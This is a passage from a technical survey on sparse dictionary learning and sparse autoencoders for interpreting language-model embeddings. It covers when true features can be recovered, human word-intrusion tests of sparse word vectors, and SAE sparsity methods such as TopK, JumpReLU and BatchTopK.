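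Suppose the dictionary has room for only two directions, and we replace "triangle" with "red triangle" and keep "red". The absolute values of the coefficients for each red triangle then sum to 1.41 instead of 2, a reduction of 0.59. But a triangle of any other colour is now 1.41 times "red triangle" minus 1 times "red", so its sum rises from 1 to 2.41. The compound dictionary therefore gives a lower average sum if more than 71% of the triangles are red.

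*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) makes the same point with the example of a person who sees a tree by a sidewalk every day and invents the word "sidewalktree". The word saves effort until the person has to describe a tree without a sidewalk, which takes a second word, "nosidewalk". Separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" are worth having when the data are varied enough to include one without the other.

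If there is room for all three directions, an L1 penalty favours including the compound however rare red triangles are, because the compound reduces the penalty by 0.59 on each red triangle and adds nothing to it on other inputs. A limit on the number of active directions doesn't create this incentive when "red" and "triangle" both fit within the limit, which is a reason to prefer a limit to a penalty as long as the limit isn't too tight. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) finds that sparse autoencoders mix correlated concepts when too few latents can be active.

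Till (2024), in *Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?*, raised the problem that sparse autoencoders trained with an L1 penalty can learn common combinations of features instead of the individual features. *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* followed this up with experiments where the true features were known. In a similar experiment in *A is for Absorption* (2024), a sparse autoencoder recovered four features perfectly when they were active independently, but not when one was active only alongside another.

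To remedy this, *MetaSAEs* (2026) trains a second sparse autoencoder to rebuild the directions of the first, and penalises directions that are easy to rebuild from a few components. The penalty would discourage "red triangle", but also "queen", for the same reason. Deciding which compounds to keep requires information that isn't in the geometry, such as whether the network treats queens differently from other female monarchs or other women.

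### When the true directions can be recovered

Suppose the embeddings are sparse combinations of the vectors in some true dictionary. We can then ask whether each embedding has only one sparse code when we know the dictionary and, separately, whether the embeddings alone determine the dictionary.

The first depends on the dictionary's *spark*, the smallest number of its directions that can be combined with nonzero weights to add up to zero. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) states that if the spark is greater than $2k$, no embedding has two different codes with at most $k$ active directions each. If one did, subtracting one code from the other would give a combination of at most $2k$ directions that adds up to zero, which is impossible when the spark is greater than $2k$.

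Any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent, so the dictionary in our example has a spark of 3. This guarantees unique codes only for $k = 1$, and uniqueness fails for (1, 1) when $k = 2$. When a dictionary has more directions than dimensions, its spark is at most the number of dimensions plus one. For an embedding of 768 numbers, the spark can therefore guarantee unique codes only up to 384 active directions. Computing the spark is NP-hard, so researchers usually can't check the condition for a large dictionary. A unique sparse code can also be hard to find. According to the textbook, efficient algorithms need directions that are close to perpendicular.

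The second question is easiest to answer when each embedding contains only one concept. The embeddings then lie on lines through the origin, one for each concept, and the directions of these lines make up the dictionary. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, extend this result to any number $k$ of concepts per embedding. They assume that the true dictionary satisfies the spark condition and that the data include enough varied examples of every combination of $k$ directions. Any dictionary of the same size that reconstructs each embedding perfectly from $k$ directions must then match the true one, apart from the order and scale of its directions.

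When the coefficients are random, $k+1$ examples of each combination of $k$ directions are enough. With 100 directions and five active at a time, that is about 450 million embeddings. With 16,000 directions and 32 active, there are about $10^{99}$ combinations, so no collection of text could contain them all. Fewer examples may be enough. *Identifiability of Complete Dictionary Learning* (2018) cites results for random codes and dictionaries with no more directions than dimensions, in which the number of examples needed for $r$ directions grows only as $r \log r$.

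Peng and colleagues prove a stronger uniqueness result that allows the size of the dictionary to vary. If every combination of $K$ concepts occurs with sufficiently varied strengths, and the directions are far enough from linearly dependent, no other dictionary can describe all the embeddings exactly with fewer than $K$ active directions. A smaller dictionary can describe them all exactly only if it uses at least $2K$ directions on some of them.

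Real embeddings could break these conditions in several ways:

- **Some concepts may not have a direction.** The circle of weekdays in some language models is an example.
- **Reconstruction is never perfect.** This may be the least serious problem. Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, prove that small enough noise leads to only small errors in the dictionary and the codes.
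- **Too many concepts may be active at once.** An embedding of a long document probably contains far more concepts than an embedding of a short sentence.
- **Concepts don't occur in every combination.** If two concepts always occur together, no method can separate them using the embeddings alone. One concept may also imply another, as "John Coltrane" implies "jazz".

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that a sparse autoencoder can fail to recover the strengths of concepts when too many are active at once. In its example, three concepts have directions 120 degrees apart in a plane and strengths of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The sparse autoencoder that minimises the paper's loss returns 0.3, 0 and 0. The paper also proves that recovery is exact in the limit where an input almost never contains more than one concept. Its model has no bias terms or L1 penalty,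 so real sparse autoencoders may behave differently.

A better algorithm wouldn't fix this example, because different strengths can produce the same embedding, as with the five directions in a plane described earlier. Here, equal amounts of the three directions cancel out, so strengths of 0.4, 0.2 and 0 would give the same embedding with a lower sparsity penalty.

When one concept implies another, their directions are not unique, but each feature is still active on the same texts. Suppose that every text about Coltrane is also about jazz. We can subtract some of the "jazz" direction from the "Coltrane" direction and compensate by increasing the "jazz" coefficient on those texts. Peng and colleagues prove that a good enough and large enough dictionary will recover when both features are active, under assumptions about how varied their activations are.

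They also consider a dictionary that is too small for all the concepts, as it probably is in practice. They prove that it still recovers a concept whose frequency is greater than a constant times the combined frequency of all the concepts that don't fit. This guarantee is weak because, if the frequency of concepts falls with the square of their rank, the number of concepts it covers grows only as the square root of the dictionary's size. Their simulations recovered many more concepts than the proof guarantees.

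### Are embeddings sparse combinations at all?

Recovery theorems assume that a sparse dictionary exists. Deng, Tao and Benton (2023) set out to test this assumption in *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models*. A sparse coding algorithm will return a code for any data, so they needed a score that would be low for sparse combinations and high for other data.

They rejected the number of nonzero coefficients (the L0) because it overestimated the true number in tests and failed to distinguish some non-sparse data from sparse data. Their *average coefficient norm* divides the average sum of an embedding's coefficients by the average size of its largest coefficient. If every code had the nonzero coefficients 4, 3 and 1, the score would be 8/4, or 2, whereas the L0 would be 3. Their *normalised loss* also counts reconstruction error, because it divides the whole sparse coding objective by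 $\lambda$ times the average size of the largest coefficient.

To check these scores, they made artificial 256-dimensional embeddings by adding up random directions from a set of 1,024. Both scores were close to the true sparsity up to about 20, then levelled off. Both also separated the sparse data from three controls: a Gaussian cloud, a cloud with the same symmetry but a few extremely long vectors, and vectors whose coordinates all had the same size but random signs. They separated the data less well when 20 directions were active in only 64 dimensions.

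Deng and colleagues then applied sparse coding to the token embeddings of several small language models, including versions of BERT and GPT-2. The embeddings all had a much lower normalised loss than Gaussian data, and the sparse codes explained over 90% of their variance. In four BERT models, every layer appeared sparse, with the first and last layers the sparsest. Some of the directions were easy to interpret. For example, the three strongest for the token "season" in GPT-2 seemed to represent television and radio shows, seasons of the year, and lengths of time.

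This is good evidence that the embeddings have some structure, but the controls don't rule out two simpler explanations. First, most of the variance could lie in a few dimensions. A Gaussian cloud with that property would also need few coefficients, but the control cloud has equal variance in every direction. A fairer control would have the same variances and correlations as the real embeddings. Second, the embeddings could form tight clusters, such as one for "season", "Season" and "seasons". One direction per cluster would give very sparse codes, even if no embedding was a combination of separate concepts.

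Later work has examined whether different dictionaries contain the same features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues argue that sparse autoencoders don't find a complete list of basic features. Larger autoencoders contain information that smaller ones miss, and many latents can be broken down further. Peng and colleagues reply that this is expected if small dictionaries learn only the most common concepts and blend some of the rest. Their theory predicts that many directions in a small dictionary also appear in every larger one.

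Researchers trained sparse autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 latents on 90 million texts embedded with two large models, Gemini Embedding 2 and Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B. About 70% of the directions in the 4,096-latent dictionaries had a match in every larger dictionary. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their directions, compared with at most 15% for principal components.

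Two directions counted as a match if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7, which is a loose standard for telling compounds from their parts. The cosine similarity between (0.71, 0.71) and (1, 0) is 0.707, so an equal blend of "red" and "triangle" would barely count as a match for "red". Peng and colleagues also compared activations, requiring a correlation of at least 0.7, and found that 60% of the features in the Gemini dictionary and 66% in the Nemotron dictionary persisted, so the agreement doesn't depend entirely on comparing directions. But a compound could also persist if its parts occur together in most texts.

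Peng and colleagues' most direct evidence that compounds break up is one latent in the 4,096-latent Gemini dictionary that was active on mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers films. The 131,072-latent dictionary had separate latents for these. Peng and colleagues treat the directions in the largest dictionary as stand-ins for the basic concepts, so the comparison can't show whether those directions are also compounds.

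## Testing sparse word and sentence vectors with human judges

People who read a list of words that activate a feature can usually convince themselves that the words share a theme. The word intrusion test guards against this by asking people to pick out a word that doesn't belong. Chang and colleagues introduced it in 2009 for topic models, which sort the words of a corpus into topics. Much of the evidence that sparse word vectors are more interpretable than dense ones has since come from this test.

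### How the test works

Researchers in this field call the coordinates of a word vector its dimensions. To test a dimension, they usually do the following:

1. Rank the vocabulary by its values on the dimension.
2. Take the top four words.
3. Add an intruder, which is a word from the bottom half of the ranking that is also in the top 10% on some other dimension.
4. Shuffle the five words and ask people which one is the odd one out.

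A judge who guesses at random is right 20% of the time. The second condition on the intruder prevents it from standing out just because it is an obscure word with low values on every dimension.

*Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations* (Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues, 2015) lists the top words of several dimensions before and after sparse coding, and we can build test items from these lists. One sparse dimension starts with *fracture*, *breathing*, *wound* and *tissue*. Almost everyone should spot an intruder like *stadium*, which ranks high on another dimension. One of the original dense dimensions starts with *sergeant*, *comments*, *critics* and *she*. If the intruder is *combat*, most people would probably miss it and choose *she*, since *combat* goes well with *sergeant*.

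Judges can also solve an item whose top words share no single concept. The paper's sample item is *naval*, *industrial*, *technological*, *marine* and *identity*. The first four words form two pairs, so a judge can find *identity* by elimination.

### From matrix factorisation to SPINE

Murphy, Talukdar and Mitchell applied the test to sparse word vectors in 2012. They factorised a large table of word co-occurrence statistics, requiring the resulting vectors to be mostly zeros and never negative. Part of the motivation came from psychology. When people describe something, they list a few properties it has and hardly ever mention properties it lacks. Someone describing Pittsburgh might mention its bridges, but not that it has no Statue of Liberty.

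Faruqui and colleagues applied sparse coding to four existing sets of dense vectors, which had 48 to 300 dimensions. The sparse versions had 500 to 3,000 dimensions, and 91% to 98% of their entries were zero. Three judges each answered 100 items for the dense vectors and 100 for the sparse ones. Their accuracies were 61%, 53% and 56% on the dense items and 71%, 70% and 72% on the sparse items. Average accuracy rose from 57% to 71%. The paper's text describes these averages as inter-annotator agreement, but its results table shows that they are accuracies. Agreement rose less, from 70% to 77%.

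All three judges improved, which is encouraging, but 100 items is a small sample. Because the judges may find the same items hard, the standard error of the 14-point difference could be as large as 7 points. The items also came from only the 25 highest-variance dimensions in each set of vectors. That is half the dimensions of the smallest dense vectors but less than 1% of the dimensions of the largest sparse ones, so we learn little about a typical sparse dimension.

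Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues (2017), in *SPINE*, ran a larger test on a new kind of sparse vector. They trained a sparse autoencoder to rebuild 300-dimensional word vectors from 1,000 hidden units. Each unit's activation $z$ is zero if its input is negative and can't exceed 1. The training loss has three terms:

$$L = \text{reconstruction error} + \lambda_1 \sum_h \max(0,\, \bar z_h - 0.15)^2 + \lambda_2 \,\frac{1}{V}\sum_{w}\sum_h z_{h}(w)\,\big(1 - z_{h}(w)\big)$$

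Here $\bar z_h$ is the mean activation of unit $h$ over the $V$ words. The second term penalises any unit whose mean activation is above 0.15. This alone doesn't make a unit sparse, because a unit could have an activation of 0.15 on every word. The third term penalises such intermediate activations, since $z(1-z)$ is zero only when $z$ is 0 or 1. Together, the two terms push each unit towards being fully active on at most 15% of words.

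They therefore limit the density of each feature separately, whereas an L1 penalty limits only the total activation. When Subramanian and colleagues tried an L1 penalty instead, they got a lower score on an automatic measure of coherence at the same reconstruction error.

The human test used 300 dimensions drawn at random from each set of sparse vectors and all 300 dimensions of the original vectors. The originals came from word2vec and GloVe, two popular sources of dense word vectors. Three crowdworkers answered each item, and the majority answer counted.

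| Vectors | Accuracy | All three judges agreed |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 23% | 22% |
| GloVe, sparse coding | 28% | 21% |
| GloVe, SPINE | 68% | 47% |
| word2vec | 26% | 18% |
| word2vec, sparse coding | 42% | 28% |
| word2vec, SPINE | 75% | 48% |

With the dense vectors, the judges did barely better than guessing, but they agreed with each other far more often than if they had been guessing, when all three would agree 4% of the time. They probably often chose the same wrong word, so agreement between judges is poor evidence that a dimension is coherent.

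We can't compare these accuracies directly with those of Faruqui and colleagues, because a majority vote is usually more accurate than a single judge. Suppose that three judges are each right 57% of the time, the accuracy Faruqui and colleagues found for *dense* vectors. If the judges make their mistakes independently and spread their wrong answers evenly, their majority answer, with ties broken at random, will be right about 68% of the time, which matches SPINE's accuracy on GloVe. Real judges tend to fail on the same items, so voting would help them less.

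The tuning also favoured SPINE over sparse coding. Subramanian and colleagues chose SPINE's settings to maximise automatic coherence, with a cap on reconstruction error, but used the sparse coding developers' recommended settings, which were chosen for performance on word similarity. Samadi, Akhondzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Sparse Interpretable Word Embeddings for Biomedical Domain*, tuned both methods for coherence and still found SPINE ahead, so tuning is unlikely to explain the whole difference. However, they used an automatic score instead of human judges.

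### Telling judges what the dimension means

Most sparse dimensions come without a name, so someone has to name each one by looking at its top words. *Word Equations* (Templeton, 2020) avoids this by building the dictionary out of words. Each of 3,000 directions is the embedding of a common noun, verb or adjective, and 11 more directions represent grammatical properties such as the past tense. The sparse code for a word reads like an equation. For example, *carbon* is 0.79 *nitrogen* plus 0.3 *fossil* plus 0.13 *wood*, among other terms. The average equation has about 20 nonzero terms.

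Because every dimension has a label, Templeton could show it to some of the judges as a hint. One item had the hint *ant* and the words *beetle*, *insect*, *devote*, *bee* and *ants*. The dense vectors came from FastText, a relative of word2vec:

| Vectors | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| FastText | 31% | 27–34% |
| Faruqui and colleagues' sparse coding | 77% | 74–80% |
| Word Equations | 80% | 77–83% |
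| Word Equations, with the label shown | 84% | 81–86% |

The label removed about a fifth of the errors, an effect that was narrowly statistically significant (p = 0.040). In the comparison that most clearly favours Word Equations over sparse coding (p = 0.00055), the judges had a hint for only one of the two methods. Without hints, the intervals for the two methods overlap.

A label also changes the task, because judges only have to find the word furthest from the hint instead of working out what four words have in common. This comes closer to testing whether a description fits a feature, but we would also want to know how judges do with a label from the wrong dimension, which Templeton didn't test. Labels can also mislead. The top words for the dimension called *shall* are *henceforth*, *herein*, *hereafter*, *thereof* and *hereby*, which are coherent, but "formal and old-fashioned" would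 describe them better than *shall* does.

The most surprising result in the table is the 77% for sparse coding, because the same method scored 28% and 42% in the SPINE test. Templeton used 3,000 dimensions where Subramanian and colleagues used 1,000, and started from different dense vectors. Templeton also removed capitalised words, single letters and anything outside the 20,000 most frequent words before choosing the top four, and drew the intruder from the bottom half without requiring it to rank high in another dimension. Any of these differences could have made the items easier, but the experiments didn't measure how much each contributed. The gap between the two tests for sparse coding is larger than most of the gaps between methods that these papers report.

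### Replacing the judges

Human judges are slow and costly, and they don't know every subject. Sun, Guo and colleagues (2016), in *Sparse Word Embeddings Using l1 Regularized Online Learning*, give the example of a dimension whose top words are *poisson*, *parametric*, *markov*, *bayesian* and *stochastic*, with *jodel*, an aircraft company, as the intruder. Someone who knows no statistics might well fail to pick out *jodel*, even though the dimension is interpretable.

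They propose an automatic substitute called DistRatio. It uses the top five words of each dimension and an intruder chosen in the usual way. If $\text{Inter}_i$ is the average distance from the intruder to the top words of dimension $i$, and $\text{Intra}_i$ is the average distance between those top words, then for $d$ dimensions

$$\text{DistRatio} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\frac{\text{Inter}_i}{\text{Intra}_i}.$$

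If the top words are 4 apart on average and the intruder is 5 from them, the dimension scores 1.25. A score of 1 means the intruder is no further from the top words than they are from each other.

Xia and Zhu (2023), in *Interpretable Neural Embedding with Sparse Words Self-Representation*, calculated DistRatio for the methods in the SPINE test. Their printed formulas swap the two distances, but their description of the results follows the original definition. For GloVe, the scores were 0.99 for the dense vectors, 1.12 for sparse coding and 1.25 for SPINE. For word2vec, they were 0.98, 1.08 and 1.28. Both sets rank the methods in the same order as the judges' accuracies. But the judges did much better on sparse-coded word2vec than on sparse-coded GloVe, even though its DistRatio was slightly lower. DistRatio seems usable for ranking very different methods but doubtful for finer comparisons.

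DistRatio may also reward sparsity directly. Its definition doesn't specify which vectors to use for the distances, and the natural reading is that each method is scored with its own. Suppose all the vectors have length 1, the top words have a value of 0.6 on the dimension and nothing else in common, and the intruder has nothing in common with any of them. Two top words are $\sqrt{2(1 - 0.36)} = 1.13$ apart, and the intruder is $\sqrt{2} = 1.41$ from each of them, so the ratio is 1.25. With a top value of 0.2, which is more plausible for a dense vector with 300 dimensions, the ratio is 1.02. Sparse vectors concentrate their length in a few dimensions, so they can get a higher score even if the top words are unrelated in meaning. Measuring all the distances in one independent set of vectors would avoid this.

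Samadi and colleagues had trouble finding enough judges with medical knowledge, so they compared dimensions with 93 categories from a medical dictionary. For each dimension, they calculated the percentage of each category's words that appeared near the top or the bottom of the dimension's ranking, and used the highest percentage as the score. The average score was 8.6 for GloVe, 9.9 for sparse coding and 18.1 for SPINE. The score covers more of the ranking than an intrusion item does, because the number of words examined grows with the size of the category. But it can't be used to identify a coherent dimension that matches none of the 93 categories.

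### How much is due to sparsity?

The sparse vectors in these tests usually differ from the dense ones in several ways at once. They have more dimensions, their values may all be non-negative, and their directions come from a different training objective.

Extra dimensions do seem to help. Subramanian and colleagues found that interpretability got worse with 500 hidden units and better with 2,000 or more, although 2,000 severely reduced performance on other tasks. But they aren't essential, at least according to DistRatio. Sun and colleagues compared several methods with 300 dimensions each:

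| Method | Zeros | DistRatio |
|---|---|---|
| Three dense methods | 0% | 1.07–1.12 |
| Sparse coding of word2vec vectors | 88% | 1.24 |
| word2vec trained with an L1 penalty | 90% | 1.39 |
| Murphy and colleagues' non-negative vectors | 89% | 1.55 |

Here the extra dimensions matter more for keeping information. Sparse coding with 300 dimensions cut accuracy on word analogies from 74% to 29%, while using 3,000 dimensions lowered it only to 67%.

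The non-negative vectors had the highest score, which fits the idea that people describe things by the properties they have. Negative coefficients can be baffling, such as the −0.25 *papal* in Templeton's equation for *autistic*. But the non-negative method also started from different data and covered only the 40,000 most frequent words, compared with 389,000 for the others, so we can't attribute the whole gain to non-negativity. Word Equations allows negative values and still scored 80% with human judges, so non-negativity isn't necessary for a high score.

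Vectors with more zeros don't always do better with human judges. Xia and Zhu report that SPINE's vectors were 85% zeros and the sparse-coded vectors were 90% zeros, yet SPINE's did far better.

The clearest way to isolate sparsity would be to add zeros without changing the directions. Guillot, Prouteau and Dugué (2023) did this in *Sparser is better* by keeping only the strongest few dimensions of each word and setting the rest to zero. Keeping 50 of a word2vec vector's 300 dimensions makes it 83% zeros. But a dimension's top-ranked words will usually have that dimension among their own 50 strongest, so its top four words barely change. The intrusion items would be almost the same as before, and judges should do about as badly on them.

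Guillot and colleagues didn't run the intrusion test, but their examples suggest the same conclusion. After they cut word2vec to 100 active dimensions per word, *insulin*, *mint* and *oxygen* shared the same strongest dimension, whose top words were *scalar*, *tablespoon*, *vesicular* and *dystrophy*. The added zeros had not made that dimension any more coherent. Sparse methods seem to pass the intrusion test because optimizing for sparsity produces better directions, while adding zeros afterwards does not.

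Cutting vectors down may still be useful for letting a person read all the dimensions that are active for a word. Guillot and colleagues aim for about ten, based on experiments on how many features people list or remember. For word2vec, SPINE and a third method, SINr, the vectors' agreement with human ratings of word similarity held up well down to about 50 dimensions but fell at ten.

### Below the top four words

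An intrusion item samples only a dimension's strongest responses. At 85% zeros, an average SPINE dimension is active on about 2,500 of the 17,000 words in its vocabulary, and the test uses four of those active words. A dimension whose top words are *oak*, *elm*, *birch* and *pine* would pass even if most of the words with weaker responses were names of banks. The label "trees" would then fit the top words but not most of the words that activate the dimension.

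Trifonov and colleagues looked for this problem in their sentence embeddings, though with their automatic coherence score and no human judges. As well as scoring each dimension's top ten sentences, they scored ten sentences chosen at random from all those that activated it. Scores closer to zero are better:

| Method, with 15 dimensions active | Data | Top ten | Ten random active | Random pairs |
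|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-SVD | captions | −2.86 | −3.06 | −3.12 |
| k-SVD | dialogue | −1.88 | −1.98 | −2.06 |
| Limit built into training | captions | −2.86 | −3.01 | −3.12 |
| Limit built into training | dialogue | −1.76 | −1.98 | −2.06 |

In every row, the advantage over random pairs falls by more than half. For k-SVD on captions, it falls from 0.26 to 0.06. The weaker responses were still slightly more coherent than chance, but judging these dimensions by their top ten sentences would make them seem much easier to interpret than they are. The same comparison would be easy to make with human judges by drawing the four words from across the whole range of active words.

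A dimension can also fail the test even though it is easy to describe. Subramanian and colleagues point out that vectors with one dimension per word would be highly interpretable in theory. But each dimension would be active on only one word, so the other three "top" words would be arbitrary words tied at zero, and judges could not reliably find the intruder. A dimension needs at least four active words to get a fair test.

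Automatic scores can also miss patterns that most people would see at once. The ten top sentences for one of Trifonov and colleagues' dimensions all began with "there is a", but the dimension scored −3.47, worse than random pairs, because the score ignores common words such as *there* and *is*.

### Training the same vectors twice

If retraining produces different dimensions, a good intrusion score applies only to the dimensions from the run that was tested. Xia and Zhu trained SPINE twice and report that its top five dimensions overlapped by only 7%. They don't explain how they matched dimensions between the runs. The order of the hidden units is arbitrary, so if they compared units by position, they would have found little overlap even between two equivalent sets.

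Guillot and colleagues trained each of their three methods ten times and found much more stable results. On one set of word pairs, SPINE's correlation with human similarity ratings averaged 0.65, with a standard deviation of 0.006. But the similarities computed from the word vectors depend only on the angles between them, so ten runs could agree almost perfectly on those similarities and still have different dimensions. To find out whether the same dimensions recur, we would have to match them between runs by their directions or activations, as Peng and colleagues did for dictionaries of different sizes.

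## Training sparse autoencoders on embeddings

Classical sparse coding solves a separate optimisation problem for every embedding, and a language model produces an embedding for every token it processes. In the small example above, it took 63 iterations to remove two of three directions. A sparse autoencoder replaces the iterations with a single pass through a small network trained to predict the codes.

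### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

The encoder turns an embedding $x$ into a code $z$, and the decoder turns the code back into an approximate embedding $\hat{x}$:

$$z = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}$$

Each row of $W_{enc}$ is a direction for reading the embedding, and each column of $W_{dec}$ is a direction for building it. The columns of $W_{dec}$ make up the dictionary. The values $W_{enc}x + b_{enc}$ are called pre-activations, and the function $\sigma$ determines which of them remain in the code. Training minimises

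$$L = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\, S(z) + \alpha\, L_{aux},$$

where $S$ penalises codes that aren't sparse and $L_{aux}$ is an optional term that keeps latents in use.

Without the last term, this is essentially the sparse coding objective. Sparse coding can choose any code for an embedding, but an autoencoder can only return codes that its encoder can compute. The resulting loss of accuracy is called the amortisation gap. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) notes that the gap is zero only if the encoder is flexible enough, and trained well enough, to return an optimal code for every embedding.

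O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) prove in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* that the standard encoder isn't flexible enough to recover every sparse code when there are more concepts than dimensions and two or more concepts can be active at once, even if an ideal algorithm could. The three directions 120 degrees apart in a plane illustrate the problem. If strengths are never negative and at most two concepts are active, every embedding has exactly one code. Concept 1 is then active in every embedding less than 120 degrees from its direction, and these embeddings form a wedge covering two-thirds of the plane. But a latent that applies a threshold to a weighted sum is active on one side of a straight line, and no straight line separates that wedge from the rest of the plane.

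In tests on artificial data with 16 concepts in eight dimensions, the codes from sparse coding matched the true codes over 10% better than those from a sparse autoencoder. Some of this advantage may come from the data, because the concepts' true strengths could be negative and many autoencoders, unlike sparse coding, can't return negative coefficients.

O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt also compared three methods on the internal embeddings of GPT-2 Small, each with a dictionary of 16,896 directions. One was a standard sparse autoencoder, one had an extra hidden layer in its encoder, and one was a form of sparse coding that took 100 optimisation steps for each batch. The interpretability score is the median F1 score of a language model that predicts, from a description of a feature, which texts activate it:

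| Method | Reconstruction error | L0 | Dead latents | Interpretability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard encoder | 0.061 | 36 | 11% | about 0.6 |
| Encoder with an extra layer | 0.055 | 31 | 22% | 0.83 |
| Sparse coding | 0.070 | 19 | 0% | about 0.6 |

Sparse coding had the worst reconstruction and no advantage in interpretability, although its codes were the sparsest. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt attribute its low interpretability score to suboptimal training, and say the high score of the extra layer still needs investigation. The result does undermine one argument for simple encoders, that a more powerful encoder would find unnatural features that people can't interpret.

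In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) point out that an encoder can get closer to the optimal sparse codes without those codes being the linguistic features researchers want.

### Ways to make the code sparse

Suppose that four latents have pre-activations of 2.0, 0.9, 0.3 and −0.5 on some embedding. The main methods give these codes:

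| Method | Code |
|---|---|
| ReLU | 2.0, 0.9, 0.3, 0 |
| ReLU with an L1 penalty, $\lambda = 0.4$ | 1.8, 0.7, 0.1, 0 |
| TopK, $k = 2$ | 2.0, 0.9, 0, 0 |
| JumpReLU, threshold 0.5 | 2.0, 0.9, 0, 0 |

ReLU sets negative values to zero and leaves the rest unchanged, so three latents are active. An L1 penalty affects the code by changing the weights during training. The second row shows the code that would minimise the sum of the reconstruction error and the penalty if the dictionary directions were perpendicular and the ReLU code rebuilt the embedding perfectly. Lowering a coefficient by $\delta$ then adds $\delta^2$ to the reconstruction error and subtracts $\lambda\delta$ from the penalty, so their sum is smallest when $\delta = \lambda/2$, or 0.2.

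To remove the 0.3 altogether, $\lambda$ would have to be at least 0.6, which would also lower the 2.0 to 1.7 and the 0.9 to 0.6. This unwanted lowering is called shrinkage. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) explains that ReLU forces a compromise because a latent's pre-activation is often slightly positive when its concept is absent. Lowering the latent's bias removes these false positives, but it also makes the activation too low for the concept's strength when the concept is present.

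TopK and JumpReLU avoid this by separating which latents are active from how active they are. TopK keeps the $k$ largest pre-activations. JumpReLU keeps every pre-activation above its latent's learned threshold. They give the same result in our example, but not in general. If the pre-activations were 2.0, 1.6, 1.1 and 0.7, TopK would still keep two, while JumpReLU would keep all four.

Learning the threshold takes some care. If the threshold moves from 0.50 to 0.51, the code for most embeddings doesn't change at all, so the loss on a single embedding usually gives no indication of which way to move it. But the average loss over all embeddings does change, because a few pre-activations lie between the two values. Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate this change from the pre-activations in a narrow window around the threshold. For latent $i$ with threshold $\theta_i$, the slope of the average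 loss is

$$\big(\mathbb{E}[I_i \mid \text{pre-activation} = \theta_i] - \lambda\big)\; p_i(\theta_i),$$

where $I_i$ is the rate at which reconstruction error rises as activations fall below the threshold, $\lambda$ is the penalty saved for each latent switched off, and $p_i(\theta_i)$ is the density of pre-activations at the threshold. Training therefore raises the threshold while the weakest activations are worth less than $\lambda$ to the reconstruction, and lowers it when they are worth more.

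BatchTopK keeps TopK's direct control over the average L0 but lets it vary between inputs. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, take a batch of $n$ embeddings and keep the $n \times k$ largest activations in the whole batch. With $k = 2$ and a batch of two embeddings, it keeps four:

| | Pre-activations | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding 1 | 2.0, 0.9, 0.3, −0.5 | 2.0, 0, 0, 0 |
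| Embedding 2 | 1.6, 1.4, 1.1, 0.2 | 1.6, 1.4, 1.1, 0 |

The code for embedding 1 now depends on which other embeddings are in the batch, which would be inconvenient after training. Bussmann and colleagues therefore replace the batch rule with a single threshold for all latents. They set it by taking the smallest activation kept in each batch and averaging over many batches. In our batch, that smallest activation is 1.1.

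On GPT-2 Small, one BatchTopK autoencoder used a single latent for some tokens and more than 80 for others. The sparsest codes were mostly for the marker that opens a text, which carries little information. BatchTopK reconstructed embeddings better than TopK at the same average L0 on both GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B, and better than JumpReLU on Gemma. But when Bussmann and colleagues fed the reconstructions back into Gemma, BatchTopK damaged the model's predictions less than JumpReLU did only at the sparsest setting, with 16 latents active on average.

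Better reconstruction doesn't seem to make latents easier to interpret. Bussmann and colleagues didn't test interpretability, but Rajamanoharan and colleagues used both human raters and an automated method, and found that randomly chosen latents from JumpReLU, TopK and Gated autoencoders were about equally interpretable. Neuronpedia's *SAEBench*, which tests autoencoders on a wider range of tasks, also found no clear differences among these three designs and BatchTopK. JumpReLU and TopK have more latents than Gated that are active on over 10% of tokens. These latents tend to be less interpretable, but they made up less than 0.06% of a JumpReLU dictionary of 131,000 latents.

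All of these designs allow a latent to be active at many strengths, and its weaker activations are often harder to explain than its strongest ones. In *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) tried removing the weak activations by setting everything that TopK keeps to 1, so the code in our example would be 1, 1, 0, 0. They mostly tested this on transcoders, which are like sparse autoencoders but predict a layer's output from its input. The average interpretability score rose, but reconstruction got worse and some latents became active very often. One was active on more than half of all tokens and had no discernible meaning, whereas no latent in the ordinary version was active on more than 10%. When they weighted latents by how often they were active, the binary version no longer scored higher. They suspect that the information usually held in weak activations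 had moved into these very common latents.

### Dead latents

A latent that is never active is called dead. TopK tends to produce dead latents because training adjusts only the latents that TopK keeps, so a latent whose pre-activation never ranks among the top $k$ is never adjusted.

Researchers call a latent dead when it has not activated for a chosen number of tokens. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) uses 10 million tokens. By the rule for features that are never active, a latent that stays inactive that long could still have a density of up to about 3 in 10 million, so it may just be very rare.

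The usual remedy is to give dead latents something to do. Suppose that the embedding is (1, 1) and the active latents rebuild it as (1, 0.2), which leaves an error $e$ of (0, 0.8). The auxiliary loss takes the dead latents with the highest pre-activations, typically 512 of them, and uses them to make their own reconstruction $\hat{e}$ of this error:

$$L_{aux} = \|e - \hat{e}\|_2^2$$

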